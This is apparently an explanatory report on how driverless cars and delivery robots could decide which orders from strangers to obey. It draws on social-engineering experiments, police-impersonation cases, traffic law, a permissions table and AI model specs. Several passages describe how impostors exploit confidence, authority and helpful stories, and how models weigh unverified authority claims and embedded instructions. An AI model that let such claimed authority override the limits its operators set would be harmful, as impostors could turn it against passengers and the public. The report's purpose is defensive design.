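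The jury did not find Summers negligent and awarded her damages too, including $1 million in punitive damages that the appeals court cut to $400,000, according to the legal blog Overlawyered. Nix went to prison. ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006) reported that prosecutors charged David Stewart, a Florida security guard, with impersonating a police officer and other crimes. A jury acquitted him.

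### The confidence heuristic

People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. The habit is often sensible, because people who know more tend to be surer of themselves, although the link can be weak and is sometimes absent. An impostor exploits the habit by sounding sure about something he has made up.

Two lines of research disagreed about how far confidence makes a speaker believable. Price and Stone, who named the confidence heuristic in 2004, found that people assumed a more confident adviser was better even when his record suggested otherwise. In 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues gave people fictional eyewitness testimony and found that a mistake badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less harm to a hesitant witness's. They argued that people assume a speaker is well calibrated, meaning confident when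 right and unsure when wrong, until they see evidence otherwise.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested both ideas. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, they received an estimate from a fictional adviser who they were told had seen the whole body. They could then revise their own estimate. The adviser was either about 95% or 30% confident, and was either always right or always wrong for the first five photographs. Accurate guesses earned participants lottery tickets for a $100 prize.

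The researchers measured the adviser's influence by how far people moved towards him:

influence = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |adviser's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears an adviser say 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the possible 20 pounds, which gives an influence of 0.75. When people learned the true weight after each guess, accurate advisers had an influence of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no reliable difference to influence. It did affect credibility ratings. On a five-point scale, the adviser who was confident and wrong scored 2.23, while the one who was hesitant and wrong scored 2.84. Tenney's finding therefore held for people's ratings, but a confident adviser who had been wrong lost no more influence than a hesitant one.

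The second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser was right. Some learned this for free, some never learned it, and some could pay one lottery ticket per photograph to find out.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident adviser | Influence of unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
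| One lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap in the first row is small enough to be chance, but the other two are not. Without feedback, people moved their own answers almost all the way to the confident adviser's, whether it was right or wrong. When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of people with a hesitant adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. People are therefore more likely to believe a confident impostor than a hesitant one, and less likely to check what he says.

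Sah and colleagues also found that confidence swayed only the people who had not bought feedback. Those who had bought it moved about equally far towards confident and less confident advisers. This fits the idea that checking protects people, but participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

Guessing weights in a laboratory is very different from receiving an order in the street, and nobody in these experiments claimed a right to be obeyed. Still, a stranger who gives a robot one order has no track record, so the encounter is most like the version without feedback. A remote assistant who checks only the callers who sound unsure will miss the most convincing liars. The company should decide which orders need checking by how much harm they could do, and apply that rule however confident the speaker sounds.

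### A stranger asks for the office key

Jan-Willem Bullée of the University of Twente and his colleagues have studied social engineering, or tricking people into giving away access or information. In a survey he describes in CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, only 3% of Dutch academic researchers said they would hand their office key to a stranger, but in his experiments 59% of employees did so.

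In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullee, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people playing offenders to the offices of 118 university employees to ask for their keys, following a script. The researchers had already warned some of the employees, chosen at random, about social engineering and explained how to counter it. Of the employees who were not warned, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who were. The margin of error on that 25-point difference is roughly 18 points either way, so the warning very probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

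Half the visitors also used authority to support their request, and this made no significant difference. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of 10 points, so authority may have helped a little. An effect as large as the 32-point advantage of a uniform over a suit in Bushman's study would probably have shown up.

The story itself seems to have been the main reason people complied. *Physical location of smart key activators* describes a related experiment in which 27 visitors asked 116 university employees for their electronic keys. The visitors presented a problem and offered to solve it by taking the key to an activator elsewhere in the building, saving the employee a walk. Of the employees, 58.6% accepted. Bullée recalls in the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) that his team often received whole sets of keys, including those to people's homes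 and cars.

A stranger could also trick a delivery robot by offering to help. Someone who says "I'll take that parcel up for you" gives no order and claims no rank, so a rule about who may give orders would not stop him. The robot needs a rule about who may receive the parcel.

### What attackers say

Authority looks much more important in studies of attacks that criminals and professional testers actually use. In *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2018) split 74 successful attacks from four books by social engineers into single exchanges between attacker and target, then looked for six principles of persuasion in each exchange. Authority appeared considerably more often than the other five. Most exchanges that used any of the principles used only one.

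In *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks*, Jones, Armstrong and colleagues found much the same in vishing, or phishing by voice. They coded 86 real scam calls from articles and videos for five broader principles. Authority appeared in 95.3% of the calls, social proof (the suggestion that other people are doing the same thing) in 90.7%, and distraction, which includes time pressure, in 89.5%. Liking, similarity and deception, counted together, appeared in 75.6%. Only 25.6% used commitment, reciprocation and consistency, as when someone feels bound to return a favour.

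These percentages are probably too high, because the researchers asked five to nine questions about each principle and counted it as present if the answer to any one was yes. A call counted as using authority if the caller claimed to belong to a reputable institution, which an honest caller from a bank would also do. Callers rarely claimed authority over the victim, so the strip-search caller, who gave orders while posing as a policeman, was unusual.

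Attackers rely heavily on authority, even though it made no measurable difference with the office keys. They may use it because it is easy to claim, so its popularity doesn't show that it works, and neither collection compared attacks that used authority with similar attacks that didn't. A visitor who walks into a university office and knows how the keys work may also already seem to belong there, in which case explicitly claiming authority would add little.

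An experiment in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, combined several of these methods in a short script. Four students rang 48 university researchers and told them that their computers were sending out spam. The caller asked whether the machine had been slow lately, which is true of most computers at some point. The caller then said that there was nothing to be ashamed of, that three other people had already had the same help that morning, and that the repair would take two or three minutes if they did it right away. To start the download, the target had to type in an employee number as a "validation code", which looked like a security check but verified nothing about the caller. Of the people who had received no warning, 46% installed the software.

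### How long training lasts

The same experiment tested how quickly a warning wears off. One or two weeks before the calls, some research groups received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests and report incidents.

| Warning | Installed the software |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) |

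With groups of eleven, a few people could have changed the results, so "two weeks" is a poor estimate of how long a warning lasts. Bullée and colleagues also counted anyone who could not recall the material as unwarned. This may have left the more attentive people in the warned groups and made the one-week result look better than it should. The same rule also makes the two-week result more worrying, because everyone in that group remembered the material and six of the eleven still did as the caller asked. They may have failed to connect the warning with the helpful person on the phone.

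Other evidence suggests that the kind of training matters. *How effective are social engineering interventions?* (2020), a meta-analysis, found that some programmes worked very well and others had no effect. Training worked better when it was intensive and when it focused on one narrow danger. In doctoral research on phishing, Xiaowei Chen compared two kinds of training with a control group. Employees who received either kind reported more of the test emails, but only role-playing made them significantly more willing than the control group to seek support. This is promising for remote assistants, because the people who ended the Mount Washington call did so together.

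Bullée recommends regular training with new material, because the effect of a single round fades and people may stop paying attention to a repeated message. A company that teaches its remote assistants about false officers only when it hires them should expect that training to have little effect by the end of the year. If there are orders that a robot should never accept from a stranger, building the refusal into its software is safer than relying on an assistant to remember the training.

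### How false police officers work

Researchers have rarely studied police impersonation. In *Police Impersonation*, Rennison and Dodge (2012) examined case files from 2002 to 2010 at three American police agencies and found that the incidents, offenders and victims differed from those in national figures on violent crime. Designers of robots and driverless vehicles therefore can't assume that police impersonators behave like other violent criminals.

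People who impersonate police have different motives. *Are You for Real?* describes criminals who pose as police to interrogate other criminals, as well as teenage pranksters, police enthusiasts and vigilantes who believe they are serving justice. A prankster may only want to see a robotaxi stop, while a robber needs it to stay stopped and open its doors, but the robotaxi cannot tell from an order to stop which of them is giving it.

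In *Recognizing Fake Cops* (2013), Parker, a retired police lieutenant, wrote that any civilian could go online and buy everything needed to fool most of the public and even some officers. The impostor's story is often simple, and an accusation of theft works well because an innocent person wants to clear it up. McDonald's argued that Ogborn had stayed partly to clear her name. In a 1949 Kentucky case that the Kentucky Court of Appeals cited, a railroad inspector who said he was a detective falsely accused a man on a golf course of stealing clubs and told him to get into a car. The 1949 court held that the frightened man did not have to ask whether the inspector was acting within his official authority.

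The inspector had a real job and used it to support an order outside its scope. *Are You for Real?* points out that bounty hunters, bail bondsmen and private security workers can also make it unclear where their authority ends. Some criminals really are police officers. Proof of identity would not expose any of these people, but checking whether the job covers the order might.

A valid access card can mislead people too. In *Real-World Social Engineering Crime*, the security writer Bruce Schneier cites a report that two thieves used a swipe card to drive a van into the London headquarters of Easynet, an internet company, and loaded it with equipment. One guard saw them on his rounds and another watched them on camera. Both assumed that people with a valid card had a good reason to take the equipment, though the card showed only that its holder could open the gate.

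### The signs of a false claim

A warning sign is useful only if false claimants show it more often than honest ones. Jones and colleagues cite a clear example: 64% of fraudulent calls in 2016 came from a different country from the victim's, compared with 6.6% of legitimate calls. No one has made a similar comparison for the signs that recur in the cases above, so a designer should treat them as reasons to check a claim, not as proof that it is false.

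One warning sign is a series of escalating requests. The strip-search caller began with questions about a purse and ended with a sexual assault. Honest officers also give orders in series, and might tell a robotaxi to stop, then reverse, then turn into a side street, all for the same purpose. A stronger warning sign is an order that the original story does not explain, such as an order to unlock the doors after the car has pulled over for a road closure.

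Isolation is another warning sign. Ogborn was in a back office without her phone, and the hoax failed after several employees discussed the call. A robot would be isolated in a similar way by an order to disconnect from remote assistance, turn off its cameras or go somewhere nobody can see it. An officer may have a good reason to move a car to a quiet street, but seldom needs to cut it off from its operator. The officer who moved the robotaxi at the Austin shooting was in contact with Waymo at the time.

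A false claimant may also resist checking, or supply a check of his own, such as the "validation code" in Bullée's telephone script or a phone number that an accomplice answers. Real officers sometimes lose patience with questions too, especially when they are busy, so irritation alone is weak evidence. Someone who has plenty of time but objects to a call to the police station is more suspicious.

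Urgency is the hardest sign to use, because real emergencies are urgent too. Bullée's callers wanted the software installed right away, but a firefighter also wants a robotaxi off a hose at once and can't be expected to explain why. Schneier mentions that police evacuated about 100 patients from a Turkish hospital after an anonymous caller said he had planted explosives there. The police searched for two hours and found none. They were still right to evacuate, because ignoring a real bomb would have been far worse. A robot should likewise take an urgent warning seriously without knowing who gave it, provided its response would be acceptable if the warning turned out to be false. Under that condition, a robotaxi can usually pull out of a fire engine's way but usually shouldn't open its doors to a stranger.

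## Deciding in advance who may order what

A robotaxi operator can work out in advance which orders a road worker or a security guard is entitled to give. It can list the orders strangers are likely to give and the roles they may claim, then decide for each combination of order and role whether the car should obey, confirm the claim first or decline. The law already covers much of this for orders about traffic.

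### The legal duty to obey

In Britain, police constables and traffic officers (civilians who patrol major roads) can direct drivers to stop or to keep to a particular line of traffic. Under section 35 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver who neglects or refuses to follow such a direction from an officer who is regulating traffic commits an offence. The section does not require the constable to wear a uniform.

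Under section 163, which covers stops in general, a driver must stop when "a constable in uniform or a traffic officer" requires it, according to the College of Policing's *Disrupting criminality*. A driver must therefore obey a plain-clothes constable who is directing cars round a crash, but need not obey one who steps into the road to stop a single car for a check.

California's main rule is narrower than section 35. Vehicle Code section 2800, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse a lawful order, signal or direction from a peace officer who is in uniform and performing duties under that code. Other sections require similar obedience to firefighters and school crossing guards wearing their insignia. Cities can add their own rules. One Californian ordinance, in American Legal Publishing's *Obedience to Police Officers and Fire Department Officials*,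 covers any lawful order from a police or fire official directing traffic and does not mention a uniform.

When a statute mentions a uniform, it limits the duty to obey a real officer and doesn't create a duty to obey anyone in uniform. The uniform is the only one of California's conditions that a camera can check.

Crossing guards have much less power than the police. A British school crossing patrol in an approved uniform can require a vehicle to stop by showing a prescribed sign, but cannot tell it where to go. Security guards and bystanders generally have no power to direct traffic on a public road, although a guard can usually tell a vehicle to leave the private land he is guarding.

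### Rules for vehicles with no driver

These older laws assume that somebody is driving. Section 35 punishes "a person driving or propelling a vehicle", and California's rule requires a wilful refusal, which is hard to attribute to software. The laws fit pavement robots even less well. Section 37 of the British Act (*Part I Principal Road Safety Provisions*, 2012 version) deals with directions to pedestrians, and a delivery robot is not obviously a pedestrian or a vehicle with a driver.

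The gap has made it harder for police to cite driverless cars. *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), by PERF, a research organisation for American police chiefs, reports that police in Austin had to swear a criminal complaint to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. They had done so three times, each time for impeding traffic. California's police could not cite driverless cars for moving violations until a state law, AB 1777, took effect in 2026.

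Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver, and the regulator can impose sanctions on the company responsible. Driving past a constable who has signalled it to stop should therefore count. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel with an acceptably low risk of committing infractions. Because some risk is allowed, a company still has to decide which mistakes to work hardest to prevent.

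Germany regulates the machine's decisions in more detail. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to follow the traffic rules by themselves. A vehicle that could continue only by breaking a rule must put itself in a low-risk state, usually a stop, and propose manoeuvres for a human supervisor to approve. It must also reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. Under a separate German regulation, police directions override signals and all other traffic rules, but road users must still take care. For example, a car that a police officer waves through a red light must still look for cyclists.

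The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, sets a similar order of priority. Drivers must promptly obey officials directing traffic, whose instructions outrank signs, signals and ordinary traffic rules. These officials must be easy to identify from a distance by day and night. The latest UN regulation on automated driving, which covers vehicle approval, requires manufacturers to show that their driving systems are safe and can comply with traffic law. Each country's own law still determines who may direct traffic, so a car that crosses a border may need a new list of people to obey.

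### The permissions table

The table below shows one way to turn these rules into settings for a robotaxi or delivery robot. "Obey" means the machine acts on the person's appearance and signal without first checking who they are, if the movement is physically safe. "Confirm first" means it waits for a check through a channel the person does not control. "Decline" means it refuses even if the person proves their identity, because nobody in that role may give the order.

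The machine recognises a role only where someone would plausibly be doing that work, such as a road worker at roadworks, a firefighter at a fire or crash, or a security guard on the guarded premises. Elsewhere it treats the person as a bystander. The owner is whoever controls the machine through a logged-in account. For a robotaxi, that is the company that runs it. Someone on the pavement who merely claims to be the owner is a bystander too.

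| Request | Police officer | Firefighter | Road worker | Crossing guard | Security guard | Helpful bystander | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey |
| Move away | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey | Confirm first | Obey |
| Go against a signal | Obey | Obey | Obey | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Open a door or hand over goods | Confirm first | Confirm first | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Obey |
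| Disclose recordings | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Obey |
| Change settings or destination | Confirm first | Confirm first | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Obey |

Anyone can make the machine stop, because the person may have seen a hazard that its sensors missed, and a short stop in a safe place usually does little harm. How long it stays stopped depends on who stopped it. A robotaxi should wait for as long as a police officer holds it, but it can drive on from a bystander once it has found no hazard and has a clear path. This makes pranks such as the stop-sign T-shirt less effective without requiring the car to ignore strangers who shout a warning.

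"Move away" in the table means leaving by a route the machine chooses. Anyone with a plausible role can give this order, because obeying a false one wastes a few minutes, while refusing a real one could block a fire engine. The crossing guard has no legal power to move a vehicle on, but can easily see when one has stopped on a crossing. A bystander may just want the parking space, for example, so remote assistance should look at the scene before the machine moves.

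Going against a signal is more dangerous, and the machine should do it only for people whose work commonly includes directing traffic past one, such as the person at roadworks who waves cars into the opposite lane. It should not do it for a crossing guard, whose job is to stop traffic for people on foot, or for its owner, who has no power to suspend the traffic laws. Police complain mostly about cars that are too cautious or fail to understand. San Francisco's deputy police chief, Nicole Jones, told PERF about a Waymo car that stopped for a motorcycle officer at a junction, then drove round him into the lane reserved for a motorcade.

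Opening a door can expose a passenger or a parcel to a robber, so even a police officer has to wait for confirmation. The wait is easier to justify because a firefighter has another way in. Waymo tells first responders to break a window if they need to get in immediately, and otherwise to call its hotline to have the doors unlocked remotely. Its cars can also unlock their doors and lower their windows after a traffic stop so that an officer can speak to a Waymo representative. A lowered window is enough for that conversation, and it would be safer to keep the doors locked until the representative has spoken to the officer. Opening any door also disables the self-driving system, so someone posing as an officer could immobilise the car by opening one.

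Road workers, crossing guards, security guards and bystanders have no right to the contents of a passing vehicle. If a bystander says that a passenger has collapsed, remote assistance should check the report at once. If it is true, the company can open the doors on its own authority.

Changes to settings or destination get similar treatment because they can last beyond the encounter. An officer may need to drive a stranded robotaxi out of the way, as one did at the Austin shooting, but a road worker doesn't need that much control to keep a lane clear. Waymo switches its cars to manual mode after a call to its hotline or a call started from a button on the steering wheel.

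*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* describes machines that always refuse commands on a fixed list, chosen by context, task or type of user. The paper calls this design simple and its refusals easy to justify, but "not very robust", since nobody can list every situation. The company should therefore add a rule for requests that match no row, and the natural one is to keep the machine in a safe place and ask remote assistance. The paper's alternative is to check commands for feasibility, safety, norms and efficiency whenever something about the request crosses a threshold. The company can use both, with the table settling common requests quickly and the checks handling the rest.

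A robot can also decide case by case, without a table. *CATWAY* (2026) gives a robot's language model three choices similar to those above (execute, ask or refuse) and a penalty, set by the operator, for each possible mistake. Somebody must still tell the model which orders count as "not permitted", as the table does.

Some orders can be given before a vehicle meets any stranger. Police in Austin worked with driverless-car companies to geofence hospitals, fire stations, schools and special events, marking them on the vehicles' maps as areas they must not enter. The police generally recommend a margin of 1,000 feet. In San Francisco, dispatchers who reroute the city's buses also call the driverless-car companies to close the same area. A car kept away from a closed street does not have to interpret an officer's gestures there, and an impostor in a fluorescent vest has one less chance to misdirect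 it.

These benefits shrink if every company draws up a different table. Jones said that her officers would not remember 50 training videos from 50 companies. The expert panel sponsored by the National Institute of Justice wanted descriptions of standard behaviours, such as pulling off the road in a safe spot, that police could expect from driverless vehicles anywhere in the United States. A common table would also show criminals what to imitate, but they can already learn most of that by experimenting on the cars.

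### When a real officer asks for too much

The only police request refused in the table is for recordings at the roadside. In the United States, the police can ask a company for video, but they generally need a warrant, subpoena or court order to force it to comply. A badge does not replace any of these, so a robotaxi should not hand over footage just because it has verified an officer's identity. It should tell the officer how to reach the company, whose lawyers can read a warrant and decide what to do in an emergency. The National Institute of Justice's panel thought video from a driverless car passing a crime scene could help investigators, but noted that its use must respect legal protections for privacy and intellectual property.

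Leaving this decision with the company has a drawback, because the footage may show its own car at fault. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told PERF that Waymo had not shown his department any video. In some cases the company said its footage showed a car operating within its parameters, but White then found body-camera video of the car breaking the law. Requiring legal process protects passengers and passers-by from casual searches, but legislators may want a quicker process for footage of the vehicle's own driving.

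British traffic law similarly distinguishes between directing a vehicle and obtaining information. Section 35 lets a constable direct a driver to a particular point on or near the road for a traffic survey, but not require anyone to provide information for it. In *R v Waterfield* (1964), discussed in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, the judges doubted that the power to stop a moving vehicle included the power to make a stationary one stay where it was, and the driver was not guilty of assaulting a constable in the execution of his duty.

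A robotaxi should not try to apply *Waterfield* in the street. If it wrongly stays put for an officer, it loses some time, but if it wrongly drives off, it may hit him. The same reasoning applies to other doubts about a stop. The College of Policing notes that stops under section 163 carry the same general obligations as any other police power, including the duty not to discriminate, but a car cannot judge whether an officer has met them. It can stop, keep its recording and let the company complain later. That approach suits orders whose effects are brief and easy to undo, but not a demand for video, because the company cannot take the footage back once the officer has seen it.

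### Five conditions for accepting an order

Once a company has a table, the machine needs a procedure for applying it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an instruction to do something, which they call X:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do X.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do X.
3. Goal priority and timing: it is able to do X right now.
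4. Social role and obligation: its social role obliges it to do X.
5. Normative permissibility: doing X violates no principle, such as a rule against causing harm.

They built part of this into a robot's software. The last two conditions meet in one rule:

the robot is obliged to do X, and has no permission to refuse X ⇒ X becomes a goal

In the example, people in two roles can oblige the robot to act. A supervisor can order anything except a reserved set of goals, which only an administrator can order. The robot is allowed to refuse if obeying might harm any agent, itself included. When it refuses, it looks up which condition failed and gives that as its reason.

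Suppose a firefighter at a burning building tells a robotaxi to reverse off a hose while a cyclist is passing behind the car. The car is programmed to reverse, and its motor and steering work, so the first two conditions hold. It has a passenger to deliver, but clearing the hose takes priority, so the third holds. The fourth holds because the table allows a firefighter at a fire to order a vehicle to move away. The fifth fails because the cyclist is in the way. The car should therefore stay where it is, tell the firefighter why, and reverse once the cyclist has passed.

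If the firefighter then tells the car to open its boot, the table requires confirmation, so the fourth condition is not yet met. If he demands the car's recordings, the fourth condition fails outright. In both cases the car can honestly say that it is able to comply but needs the company's authority.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rule on a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and it replied that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. It is sensible for a robot to accept such a promise from a trusted supervisor, but an impostor could make a similar one by telling a robotaxi that the road beyond a barrier is clear. The car should not drop a safety objection because of a stranger's assurance unless its own sensors or a second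 channel support it.

The software was also written as if the robot already knew whether a person was its superior, but people's roles are the hardest fact to establish in the street. Its two ranks are too coarse for strangers, too. A supervisor may order anything outside the reserved set, while a crossing guard should be able to order very little. Replacing the ranks with the permissions table would fix that. The rule as written would also excuse nearly every refusal, because almost any movement by a car might harm someone, so a robotaxi needs a threshold for how much risk is too much.

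Briggs and Scheutz offered their demonstrations as proof of concept and had not yet done systematic tests. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* later used their categories to set out when a person may overrule a refusal. Under its proposal, users could override refusals based on danger to themselves or on law and ethics, provided they understand the violation and accept liability. Refusals that protect other people would stand, because those people have not agreed to the risk.

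By that test, a passenger could insist on an illegal U-turn in an empty street. The table above is stricter because a robotaxi company cannot count on shifting its legal liability to a passenger, and because a car that breaks the law for anyone who accepts the blame would be useful to criminals. That test is more persuasive for a machine that one person owns and uses at home.

The wording of a refusal can matter too. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a scenario in which a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate loaded above the robot's rated capacity. The robot either complies, refuses and says it is worried about safety, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly, and people rate each response for qualities such as appropriateness and trust. A robotaxi that cannot reverse off a hose could offer to go forward, which might give the firefighter what he needs without a dispute.

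### Where instruction rankings leave the police

AI companies have written rules about whose instructions their models should follow. These rules are mainly for language models in software, but the reasoning models in robots take instructions in much the same way. The two best-known sets come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, though this is "not a strict hierarchy" and users keep some protections that operators cannot remove. OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level, which UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the higher level prevails in a conflict. Developers and users can override many defaults at the lower levels, but not the few hard rules at the top.

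OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. The company still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

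A police officer at a junction is not in either ranking. In Anthropic's terms, the officer is a non-principal human, so Claude should consider the officer's interests and wellbeing but need not act on the officer's behalf. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents, search results and similar material as information. If a robot's developer feeds the camera's view to the model in that form, the model would treat the officer's raised palm as a fact about the scene, just as it would the words on a billboard.

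Deciding in advance who may order what helps protect against impostors. Claude should by default be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message includes unverified text attributed to the operator, Claude should usually trust that text only as much as it trusts the user. It should also be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency. A delivery robot should therefore give no more trust to a man who says he is from head office and needs the parcel now than to any other stranger.

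Anthropic makes an exception for requests to be more careful. If supposed operator text tells Claude to stop swearing, Claude can comply, because it would do so for a user anyway. Anthropic also wants Claude to comply with genuine requests from the company to pause, reasoning that doing nothing is rarely harmful. The top row of the permissions table relies on similar reasoning, but that reasoning is weaker on the road, where a stopped car could be on a railway crossing or have a robber standing beside it. Whoever adapts these rules for a vehicle has to work out which action is cautious in each place.

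Rankings of principals also leave a gap, because the officer's power comes from the law and doesn't depend on the company's consent. A model might fill the gap with its own judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A well-trained model would very probably have learned that drivers obey traffic police, but it may be less reliable about the limits of a crossing guard's role or whether a badge is enough to obtain video. A robot maker also can't assume that a published specification governs the model inside its machine. The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* covers the company's general-access models, and the company notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

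It is safer for the operator to put the permissions table in the machine's standing instructions. The model then obeys the officer because a principal has told it to, and only within the limits that principal has set. An impostor who claims a higher rank gets only what the table allows for the role he is imitating. The operator should also state that a lawful police direction on traffic matters outranks the passenger and the company. Otherwise, a model that follows its ranking could obey a passenger's "keep going" and treat the officer's raised hand as background information.

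## Recognising the person and the command

A permissions table can include a rule that a robotaxi must stop for a police officer, but the car can apply the rule only once its software has worked out that an officer is there and wants it to stop. The software must detect a person, infer the person's role, read the gesture, decide whether it applies to this car, and keep the command in force until somebody releases the car. To people on the pavement, a mistake at any step looks like disobedience. Even if each of the five steps succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, the car would get the whole sequence right only about 90% of the time (0.98^5).

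### Finding the person and inferring the role

A driverless car's software constantly picks people out of the sensor data and tracks them so that the car can avoid hitting them. This requires only each person's position and direction of movement, so a car that reliably avoids police officers can still be poor at obeying them.

The software can infer someone's role from their dress, equipment and position, and from any vehicles nearby. Each of these cues can mislead on its own. Cyclists wear fluorescent vests, and an officer queuing for coffee is in full uniform but isn't directing anyone. A person in a vest who stands in the middle of a junction with a lighted wand and a patrol car behind them is almost certainly directing traffic, but may not have the authority to do so.

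At this step, the car should record only the role a person appears to be playing. Designers should have the software assess separately whether the person has the right to direct the car. If a single score covers both, an engineer who reads the log after an incident cannot tell whether the car failed to recognise the officer or classified them as not genuine.

Sometimes no one gives the order. A fire crew may be too busy to direct traffic, so the parked engines, hoses and flares are the only signs that drivers should keep out. Software that looks only for a raised palm will miss these signs.

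### Reading the gesture

Police forces teach standard traffic signals, but officers also improvise, and the same movement can mean different things in different countries. Software needs many recorded examples to handle this variety, and few are public. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets for driving research, lists only one public collection of traffic police gestures. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) describes another, which contains body movements without pictures, and releases two more.

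| Dataset | Contents | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Police Gesticulous Recognition | 21 videos of people imitating eight Chinese police gestures | Settings include rooms and pavements, where police rarely direct traffic |
| Traffic Control Gesture | 250 sequences of moving 3D body skeletons | No video, so models that work from images cannot use it |
| Acted Traffic Gestures | 8 videos of one actor, each 1 to 4 seconds long | One closed room, with the actor 1 to 2 metres from the camera |
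| Instructive Traffic Gestures In-the-Wild | 18 videos of police guiding traffic during a bike race | No labels saying what each gesture means |

Another flaw in the Chinese collection is that its labels start some time after each gesture begins. The delay gives a model more information but, according to the survey, may also train it to respond late. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 metres every second, so it can pass the officer before it responds.

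Bossen and colleagues used the acted videos to test whether vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text, could read traffic gestures without special training. They chose VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2 because these could run on a single graphics card without an internet connection, which a car may not have. The researchers gave each model eight frames at a time and had it choose among nine labels, such as "stop", "reverse", "follow" and "idle".

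The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines two measures. For the label "stop", precision is the share of the model's "stop" answers that were right, and recall is the share of real stop gestures that it caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 out of a possible 1, and human experts scored 0.70. Random guessing among nine labels would be right about 11% of the time, so the weakest model may have done little better than chance. Eight frames of this video last about a quarter of a second, which is too short to show some gestures in full and may partly explain why the experts also scored well below 1.

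The models also described the gestures badly. Bossen and colleagues scored each model's description by its similarity to a human one. A rewording with the same meaning scored around 0.80, and a sentence as vague as "A human gestures to the ego driver" (the driver of the camera's own car) scored around 0.55. The models averaged below 0.59.

In an informal trial, the researchers also showed pictures from a real street to the larger ChatGPT-4o. It suggested that a man signalling "stop" might be trying to stop something or keep his balance. It said a little girl was raising an arm to wave or point, when both her arms were at her sides. The second kind of mistake is more worrying in a driverless car, because it could make the car obey a command nobody gave.

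False detections of gestures matter more because most people near a road make no signal. Bossen and colleagues cite a finding that pedestrians communicate explicitly in only 2.7% of road crossings. Suppose a car's software detected every real gesture but also wrongly detected one in 1% of the people who made none. Out of 1,000 crossings, it would report 27 real gestures and about 10 false ones, so roughly a quarter of its reports would be wrong.

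These results are weak evidence of what today's models can do. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, general-purpose models have improved a great deal since, and the test used only eight clips of one actor. Robotaxi companies also build their own perception software and have far more recordings of real streets. The experiment does show why a developer should test a general-purpose model on gestures before relying on it, even if the model describes other scenes well.

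Under one patented rule, a driverless car stops when it is given a signal it cannot recognise. This is sensible at most junctions, where waiting takes a few seconds, although it makes the car easier to halt with false signals. It works less well when an officer is waving the car out of an ambulance's path. The rule also depends on the software detecting that it has not recognised the signal, so it does not apply if the software classifies "stop" as "go" with high confidence or mistakes the officer for an ordinary pedestrian.

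Waymo's cars have responded to police gestures for years. In 2019 the company released footage of one following a police officer's directions at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights were out. One good performance is weak evidence of reliability, but *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that an independent evaluation had found that the cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to officers' hand signals. Waymo's later trouble with hand signals arose after the car had read the gesture correctly.

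### Deciding whom the gesture is for

An officer at a junction often gives two orders at once, holding back one line of cars with a raised palm while waving cross traffic through with the other hand. If a car in the stopped line recognises the wave but applies it to itself, it will drive into the vehicles the officer has just released. Bossen and colleagues distinguish what a person intends to do from what the person intends others to do. Most software that predicts pedestrians' movements deals with the first, but following directions requires recognising the second.

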